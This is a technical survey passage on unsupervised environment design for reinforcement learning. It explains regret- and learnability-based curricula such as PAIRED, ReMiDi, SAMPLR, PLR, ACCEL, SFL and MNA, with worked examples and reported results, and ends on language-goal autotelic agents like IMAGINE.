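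In PAIRED's main example, the world is a square grid with 169 free tiles. The proposer places the solver, then the goal, and then up to 50 blocks. The designer fixes how the solver moves, how far it can see (a five-by-five-tile window) and how it earns reward. As in POET, the encoding limits what a level can contain.

Formally, a UED method is a function Λ that takes the solver's current policy π and returns a probability distribution over levels. Write U^θ(π) for the average return of policy π on level θ. Three choices of Λ lead to very different training:

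- Random levels, also called domain randomisation, give every θ the same probability and ignore π.
- A minimax adversary chooses the level with the lowest U^θ(π), where the solver does worst.
- A regret-maximising adversary chooses the level with the highest regret, max over π′ of U^θ(π′) − U^θ(π), where π′ ranges over all possible policies.

Imagine a space with only three levels:

| Level | Best possible score | Solver's score | Regret |
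|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly mastered | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Within reach | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Random selection spends a third of the attempts on each level, so two thirds go to levels where the solver can learn little or nothing. The minimax adversary always picks the impossible level, because the solver's score of 0 there is the lowest of the three. The solver can't improve on that level, so the adversary never switches. The regret-maximising adversary picks the level within reach until the solver scores 0.75 on it, when the remaining regret of 0.05 equals that of the nearly mastered level.

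Dennis and colleagues saw the same pattern in their mazes. Random placement scattered blocks without forming walls, and the minimax adversary tended to cut the goal off completely.

### How PAIRED estimates regret

Regret requires the best possible score on each level, which nobody knows in a world of any complexity. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, replaces it with the score of another agent. The protagonist is the solver that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is an extra solver that attempts the same levels. With π^P and π^A for their policies, the estimate is

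REGRET^θ(π^P, π^A) = U^θ(π^A) − U^θ(π^P).

In each round, the adversary builds a level, both solvers attempt it several times, and training updates all three. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues calculated the regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. They also tried training both solvers on the ordinary maze reward while still rewarding the adversary with the regret, which led to more complex behaviour.

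An impossible level gives the adversary no reward, since both solvers score zero. Among possible levels, the reward favours the easiest one that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. A solver that reaches the goal after M of T allowed steps scores 1 − 0.9M/T. If T is 250, the antagonist scores 0.91 on a level it solves in 25 steps and 0.64 on one it solves in 100. If the protagonist fails both levels, regret is higher on the shorter one.

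A weak antagonist makes the regret estimates inaccurate. Suppose it scores 0 on the impossible level, 0.99 on the nearly mastered one and 0.25 on the one within reach. The estimated regrets are then 0, 0.04 and −0.05, while the true regrets are 0, 0.05 and 0.5. The adversary therefore chooses the nearly mastered level, and the protagonist gets no practice on the level where it could improve most. If the protagonist and antagonist are equally good on every level, all the estimates are zero and the adversary gets no signal to learn from.

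Luck, by contrast, inflates the estimated regret. Suppose both solvers succeed in 30% of their attempts at a level where success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. If any of the antagonist's attempts succeeds, its best score is 1 and the protagonist's average is about 0.3, so the estimated regret is about 0.7 even though neither solver is better.

The estimate also depends on how the adversary builds levels. Dennis and colleagues tried having the adversary go through the grid tile by tile, placing the solver, the goal, a block or nothing on each. The longest routes that solvers learned averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the usual method. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary is more likely to produce impossible levels this way. Solvers can't learn on such levels, and the adversary gets no regret signal to improve from.

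Dennis and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the antagonist: letting whichever of two agents currently did better play the role, and using a larger population of agents. Both did worse than a single fixed antagonist, perhaps because the adversary and the antagonist could no longer learn to work together. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) instead gives the adversary and both solvers bonuses for varied behaviour and adds behavioural cloning. With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as methods that store and replay useful levels.

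### The minimax-regret theorem

A minimax-regret policy is one whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist plays such a policy under two conditions:

1. The protagonist, the antagonist and the adversary are in a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can do better by changing its behaviour alone.
2. The antagonist and the adversary are jointly a best response to the protagonist, so they can't do better by changing their behaviour together either.

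Then π^P belongs to argmin over π^P of max over (π^A, θ) of REGRET^θ(π^P, π^A). The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player that wins exactly what the protagonist loses. The game is therefore zero-sum, and the theorem follows from a standard result for such games.

The second condition excludes the weak antagonist in the example, because an antagonist that scored 0.25 on a level where 0.8 is possible could do better together with an adversary that chose that level. With the first condition alone, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is poor. Neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium, and they note that learning with several agents may never settle.

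A further theorem explains why low worst-case regret is desirable. Suppose every score counts as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then every minimax-regret policy does too. To see how minimax regret differs from minimax, suppose policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Minimax selects A, whose worst score is 0. Minimax regret selects B, because B's highest regret is 1 and A's is 100.

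In the maze experiments, PAIRED's solvers did much better than those trained with a minimax adversary or on random levels when tested on hard, human-designed mazes that never appeared in training. In Labyrinth, they reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the minimax adversary and 0% for random levels. In Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. The individual percentages are rough because each method had only five training runs with ten trials per run.

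The theorem covers every level in the space but no others, and it treats them all alike, whether they will occur daily in use or never. This creates two problems for a designer, and both remain even if the system can calculate regret exactly.

### Levels whose regret training can't reduce

The theorem about success assumes that one policy can succeed wherever success is possible. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) study what happens when no such policy exists. Their main example is a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the solver, with the goal at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The solver gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end.

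If the solver turns left with probability q, its average score is 2q − 1 in the left maze and 1 − 2q in the right one. The best possible score in each is 1, so the regrets are 2 − 2q and 2q. The larger regret is smallest when q is one half, where both equal 1, so practice cannot bring the larger regret below 1.

Suppose the space also contains ordinary mazes where the reward is at most 0.9 for success and 0 for failure. Their regret can't exceed 0.9, so an adversary with exact regret keeps choosing the two T-mazes, each half the time. The solver has nothing left to learn there and gets no practice on the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The minimax-regret theorem doesn't prevent it, because a solver that flips a coin in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze still has the lowest possible worst-case regret, which is 1.

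They confirmed this in several experiments that gave the adversary exact regret. When T-mazes were available, a standard method that stores and replays high-regret levels trained its solvers almost entirely on them, and those solvers did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another test, the adversary could blindfold the solver, and nearly all the replayed levels were blindfolded ones. Those solvers still solved many of the test mazes, so the damage varied between experiments.

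The clearest failure came in a guessing game with 64 levers, only one of which wins. The adversary decides whether the solver can see which one. The reward is 1 or −1 in a visible game and 10 or −10 in a hidden one. Random guessing in a hidden game scores about −9.7 on average, so its regret is about 19.7, whereas regret in a visible game can't exceed 2. The standard method therefore trained almost entirely on hidden games. Its solver guessed right about once in 64 tries, which is the best possible in hidden games, but it also failed when it could see the winning lever.

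Beukman and colleagues address this by solving the regret game in stages. Once the solver has a minimax-regret policy, they freeze its behaviour for every sequence of observations that could arise on the levels the adversary has been using. They then remove those levels and play the game again on the rest, letting the solver change only the behaviour that isn't frozen. They repeat this until no levels remain. In the T-maze example, the solver keeps its coin flip and then learns the ordinary mazes, which it can tell apart by sight.

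They prove that each stage leaves the solver's regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises its highest regret on the remaining levels. The resulting policy may still not be the best possible on those remaining levels, because the solver must begin with its frozen behaviour on any level that at first looks like a T-maze. They call the objective Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret and the algorithm ReMiDi.

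In the lever game, ReMiDi's solver always chose correctly when it could see the answer. In a robotics test with four simulated bodies, the solver had to walk forward in some levels and guess a hidden action in others. ReMiDi's average walking scores ranged from 193 to 344, and the standard method's ranged from −50 to 126.

Beukman and colleagues built these environments to contain regret that training can't reduce, and they say such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy can do well on every level. In others, the rough estimates of regret commonly used may hide the problem, so it could become more serious as the estimates improve. Their algorithm also requires information about which sequences of observations each set of levels can produce. They could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but they concede that doing so may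 be impractical elsewhere.

### How a curriculum changes which policy is best

The coin flip is a good strategy only for someone who knows nothing about how often each T-maze occurs. If the goal will be on the left nine times out of ten in actual use, a solver that always turns left averages 0.8, and the coin flip averages 0. The regret calculation does not include these frequencies. An adversary that favours some levels also changes how often the solver sees each level during training.

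Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this effect curriculum-induced covariate shift. Let P be the distribution of levels in the curriculum and P̄ the distribution in real use. The shift does harm if, after some history of observations, the best policy under P differs from the best policy under P̄. If the curriculum still includes every kind of level, this can happen only when something that matters is still hidden from the solver at that point. For example, showing a robot too many hidden walls distorts its decisions, but showing it too many visible ones doesn't, since it can see whether a wall is there. The thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes this biased data as a drawback that comes with the benefits of a curriculum.

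Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which the solver crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the solver can't tell which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. In real use, the apple is correct 70% of the time, so always eating the apple earns 2.1 on average and always eating the banana earns 3. If a curriculum raised the apple's share to 80%, the averages would be 2.4 and 2, and the solver would wrongly learn to eat the apple. The best choice switches from the banana to the apple when the apple's share passes 10/13, or about 77%.

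Maximising regret makes matters worse because it keeps changing the shares of apple and banana levels. When the solver favours apples, regret is highest on levels where the banana is correct. Once the solver switches to bananas, regret remains only on levels where the apple is correct. In the experiment, the curriculum kept changing which fruit was correct, and the solver did worse than one trained on random levels.

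The simplest fix, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, is to draw the hidden factor at its real frequency and let the curriculum choose everything else. This worked in the fruit game, where the apple's share stayed at 70% while the number of rooms grew with the solver's ability. It works less well when the solver needs extra practice with the hidden factor. A self-driving car should train on icy roads more often than it will encounter them, but it shouldn't learn to treat every road as icy and drive too slowly in good weather.

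Their method for such cases, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the solver learns from them. At each moment, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state, then redraws the hidden ice according to the real frequencies, given everything the solver has observed so far. The solver's action runs in this copy, and training uses the resulting reward and next state. The solver therefore practices skids it would rarely meet on natural tracks, while the consequences it learns from reflect how common ice really is.

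Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal on this corrected training data is also optimal under the real frequencies, in every situation that training covers. When the curriculum seeks out the highest-regret levels, a policy within a small margin of optimal on those levels is within that margin on every level, including rare ones.

They tested this on a simulated racing game with invisible ice, in which about 6% of the track was icy on average under the natural mix. These are the mean scores on Formula 1 tracks over ten runs:

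| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Regret-based replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding on the natural mix and did clearly better with 40% or 60% ice. The uncorrected regret-based method did worst in every row. It gave the solver too little ice, the opposite of the bias in the car example. Ice-free tracks allow higher scores, and regret grows with the scores available, so the easy tracks probably produced the larger regrets. A designer who had guarded only against excessive caution would not have been prepared for this bias.

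SAMPLR requires the real frequencies of the hidden factors and a simulator that can return to any exact state. The rules supply these frequencies for dice or cards, but somebody has to collect data for road ice. SAMPLR also assumes that the curriculum never drops any kind of level that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximising adversary can break this assumption by proposing only levels like the T-mazes. SAMPLR would then correct the frequencies within those levels, but the solver would still get no practice on the others.

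## Estimates of regret and learnability in level replay

Replay methods work without PAIRED's adversary or antagonist. A random generator produces levels, the solver tries them, and an algorithm stores the highest-scoring ones for further practice. The standard method in the T-maze and racing experiments worked this way. In its basic form no proposer learns, so the designer controls training through the generator, which fixes the task space, and the score, which determines which of those tasks the solver practises. The algorithm computes the score from the solver's attempts, and a bad score can waste most of the training.

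### Storing, replaying and mutating levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced the basic method, known as PLR, in *Prioritized Level Replay*. Before each episode, PLR chooses at random between a new level and a stored one. Stored level i comes up with probability

Prioritized Level Replay samples a previously seen level i for replay with probability P(i) = (1 − ρ) · hᵢ / Σⱼ hⱼ + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ), with hᵢ = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β). Here rankᵢ is the level's position when levels are sorted from highest to lowest estimated learning potential, and a smaller β concentrates replay on the top-ranked levels. The second term favors levels that have not been sampled recently, where c is the number of episodes sampled so far and Cᵢ is the episode at which level i was last sampled. The designer sets ρ, the weight on this second term.

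Here rankᵢ is the level's position when the highest score comes first, c is the number of episodes so far, and Cᵢ is the episode in which the solver last played the level. The constant β sets how strongly the ranking counts. The term weighted by ρ favours levels the solver hasn't played for a long time, because their scores reflect how it performed back then. Suppose there are three stored levels, β is 1 and ρ is 0.3. In order of rank, the solver last played them 1, 2 and 7 episodes ago. Their replay probabilities are then 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34, so the lowest-scoring level is still chosen about a third of the time.

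The original score was the average size of the solver's prediction errors on the level. On a level at the edge of its ability, the solver's results keep changing, so its predictions are often wrong. On a level it cannot solve, it always fails and soon learns to predict failure, so its errors become small. Jiang and his co-authors tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels, and it improved results on unseen levels in 10 of the games.

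PLR also trains on the new random levels, and *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that this weakens its guarantees. Let q be the share of episodes that replay stored levels, and let B⁺ and B⁻ be the highest and lowest possible returns. If the replay picks levels by exact regret and training reaches an equilibrium, the solver's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q) of the lowest possible. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the episodes replayed, this margin is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. The paper's variant, robust PLR, plays new levels only to score them and trains only on replayed ones. This removes the margin and gives the solver the same minimax-regret guarantee as PAIRED, even though it trains on less data.

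ACCEL, published in 2022, adds mutation to level replay. It makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, such as adding walls to a maze, and stores the edited levels that also score well. POET similarly derives new obstacle courses from old ones, but it uses fixed thresholds where ACCEL uses an estimate of regret.

### Two scores and what they assume

Like PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL have to estimate regret. The two usual scores rely on the solver's value estimate V(s), a prediction of the reward it will still collect from state s. At each step, the error in this prediction is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The advantage Aₜ = Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ adds up the errors from step t onwards, with λ controlling how quickly later ones fade. It is positive when things went better than the solver predicted. For an episode of T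 steps, the scores are:

- positive value loss (PVL) = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)
- maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)), where R_max is the highest return the solver has ever had on the level.

PVL compares the solver with its own current results. If the solver always fails a level that it could learn, and predicts that failure, PVL is zero even if regret is large. MaxMC uses the solver's best result to date, so it doesn't depend on current results, but it requires at least one good attempt. Both scores also assume that V is accurate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still describes these two scores as the typical ones.

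Both scores depend on how accurate V is, as a task with a single decision and a reward of 1 or 0 shows. Let p be the solver's success rate and suppose V equals p exactly. The solver beats its prediction by 1 − p with probability p, so PVL averages p(1 − p). After the first success, MaxMC is 1 − p, which is the true regret if a perfect solver would always succeed. Both scores are sensible in this case. Now suppose the solver can't tell the levels apart and V is 0.5 for all of them. PVL averages 0.5p, so it is highest on the levels the solver has already mastered. MaxMC is 0.5 on every level the solver has solved at least once.

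### The test in "No Regrets"

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the scores work in practice, mainly in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot crosses an 11-by-11-metre map with walls. The robot knows the direction of its goal but not the map, and it senses obstacles only within six metres. The researchers took the best run of PLR with MaxMC, collected 2,500 random levels and sorted them into ten equal bins by the solver's success rate. They then had the solver play each level again and compared the level's scores with the solver's success rate, p, and the level's learnability, p(1 − p).

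MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the solver had already mastered often ranked alongside those it could only sometimes solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value estimate causes this, because a robot that sees so little of the map can't judge how well an attempt is likely to go. The single-decision example above shows how this could happen.

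The comparison comes from one run in one environment, but they also measured what several methods kept in their stores, averaged over training and three runs:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
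| Selected by learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The highest possible learnability is 0.25. The solvers trained with PLR and ACCEL mostly practised on levels they could already solve, although both methods are meant to select the levels with the highest regret.

### Learnability and Sampling For Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues proposed using learnability itself as the score. The table compares it with regret for a task where a perfect solver would always earn a reward of 1:

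| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Regret 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Regret is highest for the task that the solver never completes, which gives it no successful attempts to learn from. One justification for learnability, p(1 − p), is that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product roughly measures expected improvement. Rutherford and colleagues add that Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier derived the formula for two simple learning settings, in which choosing the most learnable task gives the largest expected gain at each training step. Learnability is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

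The formula p(1 − p) can be derived from a policy with one adjustable number x. If the policy's success rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the slope of p with respect to x is p(1 − p), so a small increase in x raises the success rate most when p is one half. The derivation assumes that changing the policy changes p.

With its default settings, their method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), generates 5,000 random levels and lets the solver play each for 2,000 time steps, without training, to estimate p. It stores the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability. For the next 50 training updates, the solver practises on 256 levels at a time, half from the store and half new. SFL then discards the store and builds another. On the robot task, after tuning, the researchers stored only 100 levels and trained the solver only on those.

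They compared SFL with random levels, PLR and ACCEL, using a new test of robustness. For each trained solver, they generated 10,000 random but solvable levels, ran ten attempts on each, and selected the α per cent with the lowest success rates. Because some of these levels had scored low only by chance, they ran the solver on them again and averaged the new success rates. Each method was therefore tested on the levels where its own solver did worst.

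- In JaxNav with one robot, all methods did about equally well on average, but SFL did better on the worst levels. Only an "oracle" that ranked levels by 1 − p, after removing the impossible ones, matched it on both the worst levels and a hand-designed set.
- With four robots on the map, SFL scored each level by the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the robots. It beat every other method, while PLR and ACCEL did no better than random levels.
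- In Minigrid, the kind of maze used for PAIRED, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed levels, and SFL did best on the worst ones. With half as many walls, the methods hardly differed.
- In XLand-Minigrid, where each task is a set of rules drawn from a database of three million, SFL beat PLR and random selection. ACCEL did not apply, because the database was fixed.

The oracle's success suggests that regret is a reasonable objective and that the problem lies in the estimates. That success also depended on knowing which levels are possible. When the researchers ranked all levels by 1 − p, the impossible ones came first and the solver did badly.

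Much of SFL's advantage comes from leaving out levels that the solver always or never solves. When Rutherford and colleagues gave all the remaining levels the same score, the method still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by less than SFL did. In JaxNav, a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did slightly better than one that peaked at 0.5.

The method also relies on fast simulation. A run on the single-robot task took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for robust PLR, because the simulator can play thousands of levels in parallel on one graphics processor. With a physical robot, or a website that takes seconds to load, the attempts needed to measure p could take longer than the training.

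### The coin-flip test

Suppose the kitchen robot's list of chores includes predicting whether a tossed coin will land heads up. Its success rate is 0.5 whatever policy it follows, so learnability stays at 0.25, the highest possible value, even though the robot has nothing to learn. If 100 of the 5,000 candidate levels were like this, they could take up most of a store of 100.

Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with a pass-or-fail result. This excludes the coin but allows Beukman and colleagues' T-mazes, where nothing is random but the solver still has to guess. The solver succeeds half the time, so learnability again stays at 0.25.

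PVL and MaxMC also fail on the coin. Even with an accurate value estimate of 0.5, PVL averages 0.25 and MaxMC stays at 0.5. Exact regret is correctly zero there, since no solver could predict the coin more than half the time. But exact regret fails on the T-mazes, where practice can't reduce the regret.

A designer could instead track how p changes. Jiang and colleagues warned in 2020 that replay may collapse onto a few levels unless a level's score falls as the solver revisits it, and they compared PLR with an earlier method that scores levels by the slope of recent returns. For a level decided by a coin toss, that slope averages zero. But detecting a rise in p from 0.5 to 0.6 at two standard errors would take roughly 200 attempts before the change and 200 after it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) rejects reward trends because training visits many tasks only a few times.

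*Avalon-M1* instead adapts PLR to training without a value estimate. As in GRPO, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with its group's average. A task's score is a running average of the mean absolute difference, with a weight of 0.8 on the newest group. When rewards are pass or fail and the solver passes a share p of its attempts, the mean absolute difference is 2p(1 − p), so the score ranks tasks by learnability. The same is true for a language model that trains on pass-or-fail problems with GRPO, and a problem decided by a coin flip would still score highest even though the model can't learn to do better on it. Small groups also make the estimate noisy. With eight attempts, a task that the solver passes 95% of the time produces at least one failure, and so a score above zero, in about a third of groups.

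### Scores that look inside the attempt

Learnability depends only on how often the solver succeeds. Two mazes that the solver completes half the time both score 0.25, even if it gets lost in one and fails to unlock a door in the other.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues built mazes in which the solver sometimes has to fetch a key to open a locked door. Most random layouts don't require the key, because there is another route or the door is in an irrelevant place. The researchers argue that PVL measures the wrong kind of surprise, because it counts only results that are better than expected, while a hard level should produce worse ones.

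Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), uses the disappointments. Suppose the solver starts with a value estimate of 0.4, finds the key, raises its estimate to 0.7, and then runs out of time with no reward. If the estimate at the key is right and the world is deterministic, a better solver could earn at least 0.7 by repeating the route to the key and continuing as the current policy usually does. In symbols, with V accurate,

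regret ≥ maxₖ [γᵏV(sₖ) + rewards collected before step k] − V(s₀).

MNA subtracts a mixture of V and the rewards that followed, instead of V(s₀) alone, and averages the result over the episode. On this attempt, PVL would be zero with λ at 1 and γ close to 1, while the gap between the optimistic estimate and the actual result is about 0.7. An overoptimistic V could also give impossible levels high scores, so MNA sets the score to zero for any level the solver has never solved. This removes impossible levels, but also possible ones that the solver has not yet solved.

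The same researchers also brought back the learned proposer. Their generator, DEGen, builds a level while the solver explores it, filling in only the squares that come into view. It can therefore receive a reward for each part of the level, whereas a generator that builds the whole maze first gets a single reward at the end. These are the average success rates on hand-designed test levels, with eight runs per method. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes into storage places:

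| Method | Plain mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

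No score is best everywhere. MNA helped greatly in the key mazes, but in Sokoban ACCEL did better with MaxMC. Mead and colleagues suggest that most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the others are already hard, so a score that selects for difficulty is less necessary. A bad score can also be much worse than none. In the key mazes, random levels gave 0.52 and PLR with PVL gave 0.03.

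The score also matters more when a proposer learns from it. When Mead and colleagues rewarded DEGen's generator with PVL or MaxMC, the solver did no better than with random levels. A trained generator produces whatever levels a faulty score favours, whereas a replay method can only pick the wrong ones from a random supply. In larger key mazes of 21 by 21 squares, though, random generation became the weak point. DEGen with MNA reached 0.80, compared with 0.43 for PLR and 0.31 for ACCEL with the same score, but it took about four times as long to train.

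### Prediction error and transfer between tasks

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add two measurements to PVL. They train a model to predict what the world will do next after each action, and they add its average error to the score, on the grounds that a solver that misunderstands the world will misjudge its future rewards. They also measure Co-Learnability, the average drop in the difficulty scores of the levels replayed at step k + 1 after the solver has practised task i at step k:

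CLᵢ(k) = (1/|Tₖ₊₁|) Σⱼ [Dⱼ(k) − Dⱼ(k + 1)],

where Tₖ₊₁ is the set of replayed levels and Dⱼ is the difficulty score of level j. This comes closer than the other scores to asking whether a task is useful beyond itself. But nothing on the right-hand side identifies task i, so all the tasks practised at the same step get equal credit.

After 10,000 training updates, TRACED solved 66% of attempts on twelve unseen mazes across ten runs, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust PLR. With 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and robust PLR 65%, so TRACED's advantage over robust PLR is mostly that it needs fewer updates. Cho and colleagues report TRACED only at 10,000 updates because both it and ACCEL became unstable in longer single runs.

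The TRACED experiments also included POET's obstacle courses, where a course counted as challenging if it exceeded at least two of four limits on stumps, gaps, roughness and stairs. After 10,000 updates, 14.6% of TRACED's stored courses were challenging, while ACCEL had none even after 20,000. The harder practice helped only a little on the hardest tests, where TRACED's success rates were 3% on stairs and 2% on gaps.

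Most of the gain came from the prediction error. In a smaller comparison on the mazes, the full method solved 70% of attempts, the version without Co-Learnability 65%, and the version without the prediction error 40%, which was below ACCEL's 49%. But too much weight on the prediction error sharply reduced performance. When the researchers multiplied it by 100, the solver succeeded in only 7% of attempts. They acknowledge that the prediction error also becomes noisy in worlds with a lot of randomness. A coin toss stays unpredictable even after the model has learned the rest of the world, so adding the prediction error would further raise that world's score.

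In a test with several robots in JaxNav, TRACED did about as well as SFL without using extra attempts to measure success rates. The comparison used three runs and about a fifth as much training as the original SFL experiments.

### Whether anyone wants the task

A success rate near one across the stored tasks suggests that the solver is practising what it already knows, and a rate near zero suggests that the tasks are impossible or that the solver is not ready for them. A designer can measure this rate without knowing how to solve any of the tasks, provided that the judge records success correctly. SFL can also use the same measurement to choose the next tasks.

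But each of these scores depends only on the solver's behaviour, so a useful chore and a pointless one can still get similar scores. Co-Learnability doesn't solve this, because it measures progress on the other stored tasks. If the kitchen robot's store contained only ways to fold napkins, practising a swan fold could make the robot better at a fan fold, and both tasks would score well.

Whether this gap shows up depends on the choice of test. Rutherford and colleagues call hand-designed test levels arbitrary, which is a fair criticism if the aim is robustness over everything the generator can produce. But for a designer with particular uses in mind, success on 10,000 random levels may have little to do with success on the few hundred that matter. In Minigrid, SFL was clearly ahead on its worst random levels but about even with the other methods on the hand-designed ones.

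When the designer can list the wanted tasks, the learnability score can take them into account. According to Rutherford and colleagues, Tzannetos and colleagues extended their own learnability score in 2024 to cases where the target distribution is known. The extended version chooses tasks that are both learnable and correlated with learnable target tasks, and it outperformed the version without targets. Rutherford and colleagues treat this as a different problem from theirs, because unsupervised environment design assumes that nobody has specified the targets.

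## IMAGINE and LMA3: goals composed in language

The replay scores measure how well the solver does on a task, whatever the task is about. A designer who can put a goal into words can more directly influence what the solver practises. IMAGINE and LMA3, two systems from overlapping research groups, let an agent compose its own goals as sentences. IMAGINE's sentences come from a small invented grammar, and LMA3's from a pretrained language model.

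### Autotelic agents and goals in words

Both systems are autotelic agents, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two forms of machine curiosity. Some agents earn an internal reward for meeting something new or surprising, while autotelic agents earn it for achieving goals they generated themselves. A goal is a pair g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal and R is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. For the kitchen robot, z could be the sentence "put the red mug in the sink", converted into a list of numbers, and R a function that returns 1 when the mug is there. The agent therefore supplies the goal and the test, and the world supplies the starting situation and the rules.

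Many earlier agents represented a goal as a target state, such as a picture or a set of coordinates. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, point out that a target state includes details the agent can't control. An agent can't match a picture of a garden under a blue sky on a grey day, but it can "go to the garden" in any weather. Sentences also recombine, so an agent that knows "pick up the apple" and "cut the carrot" can form "cut the apple". People can also supply and read goals written as sentences. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), the agent gets its first goals from a tutor's sentences and recombines them into goals the tutor never mentioned. Teodorescu and colleagues warn that recombination also produces many goals that nobody could achieve.

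### IMAGINE: a partner who describes what happened

In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) placed their agent, a disc with a gripper, in a flat simulated world called Playground. Each scene contains three objects, each red, blue or green, of 32 possible types, including dogs, cactuses and lamps. The agent can move, grasp and let go. Animals grow if it brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. A small grammar with the verbs "go", "grasp" and "grow" generates 256 sentences describing achievable goals, such as "grasp red cat".

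The agent starts with no language and no reward function. A program, which the researchers call the social partner, plays the role of a parent:

1. The agent picks a goal sentence. Until it has heard any, it uses random numbers instead.
2. The partner sets up a scene with whatever the goal requires, plus some distracting objects.
3. The agent acts until the episode ends.
4. The partner describes what the agent achieved, for example "you grasp red cat". The agent drops the "you" and adds the rest to its list of known goals.
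5. The agent trains its reward function as a classifier. The final scene paired with a sentence the partner used counts as a success, and the same scene paired with a known sentence the partner left out counts as a failure.

The policy then learns from this reward function. The partner never gives orders or rewards. Colas and colleagues argue that describing an outcome afterwards is easier for a person than giving instructions in advance, because the person doesn't need to know what is possible.

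The agent invents goals by swapping words in sentences it knows. If two of these sentences differ by one word, it treats the two words as interchangeable. For example, it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Once imagining is switched on, half of the goals the agent pursues are invented.

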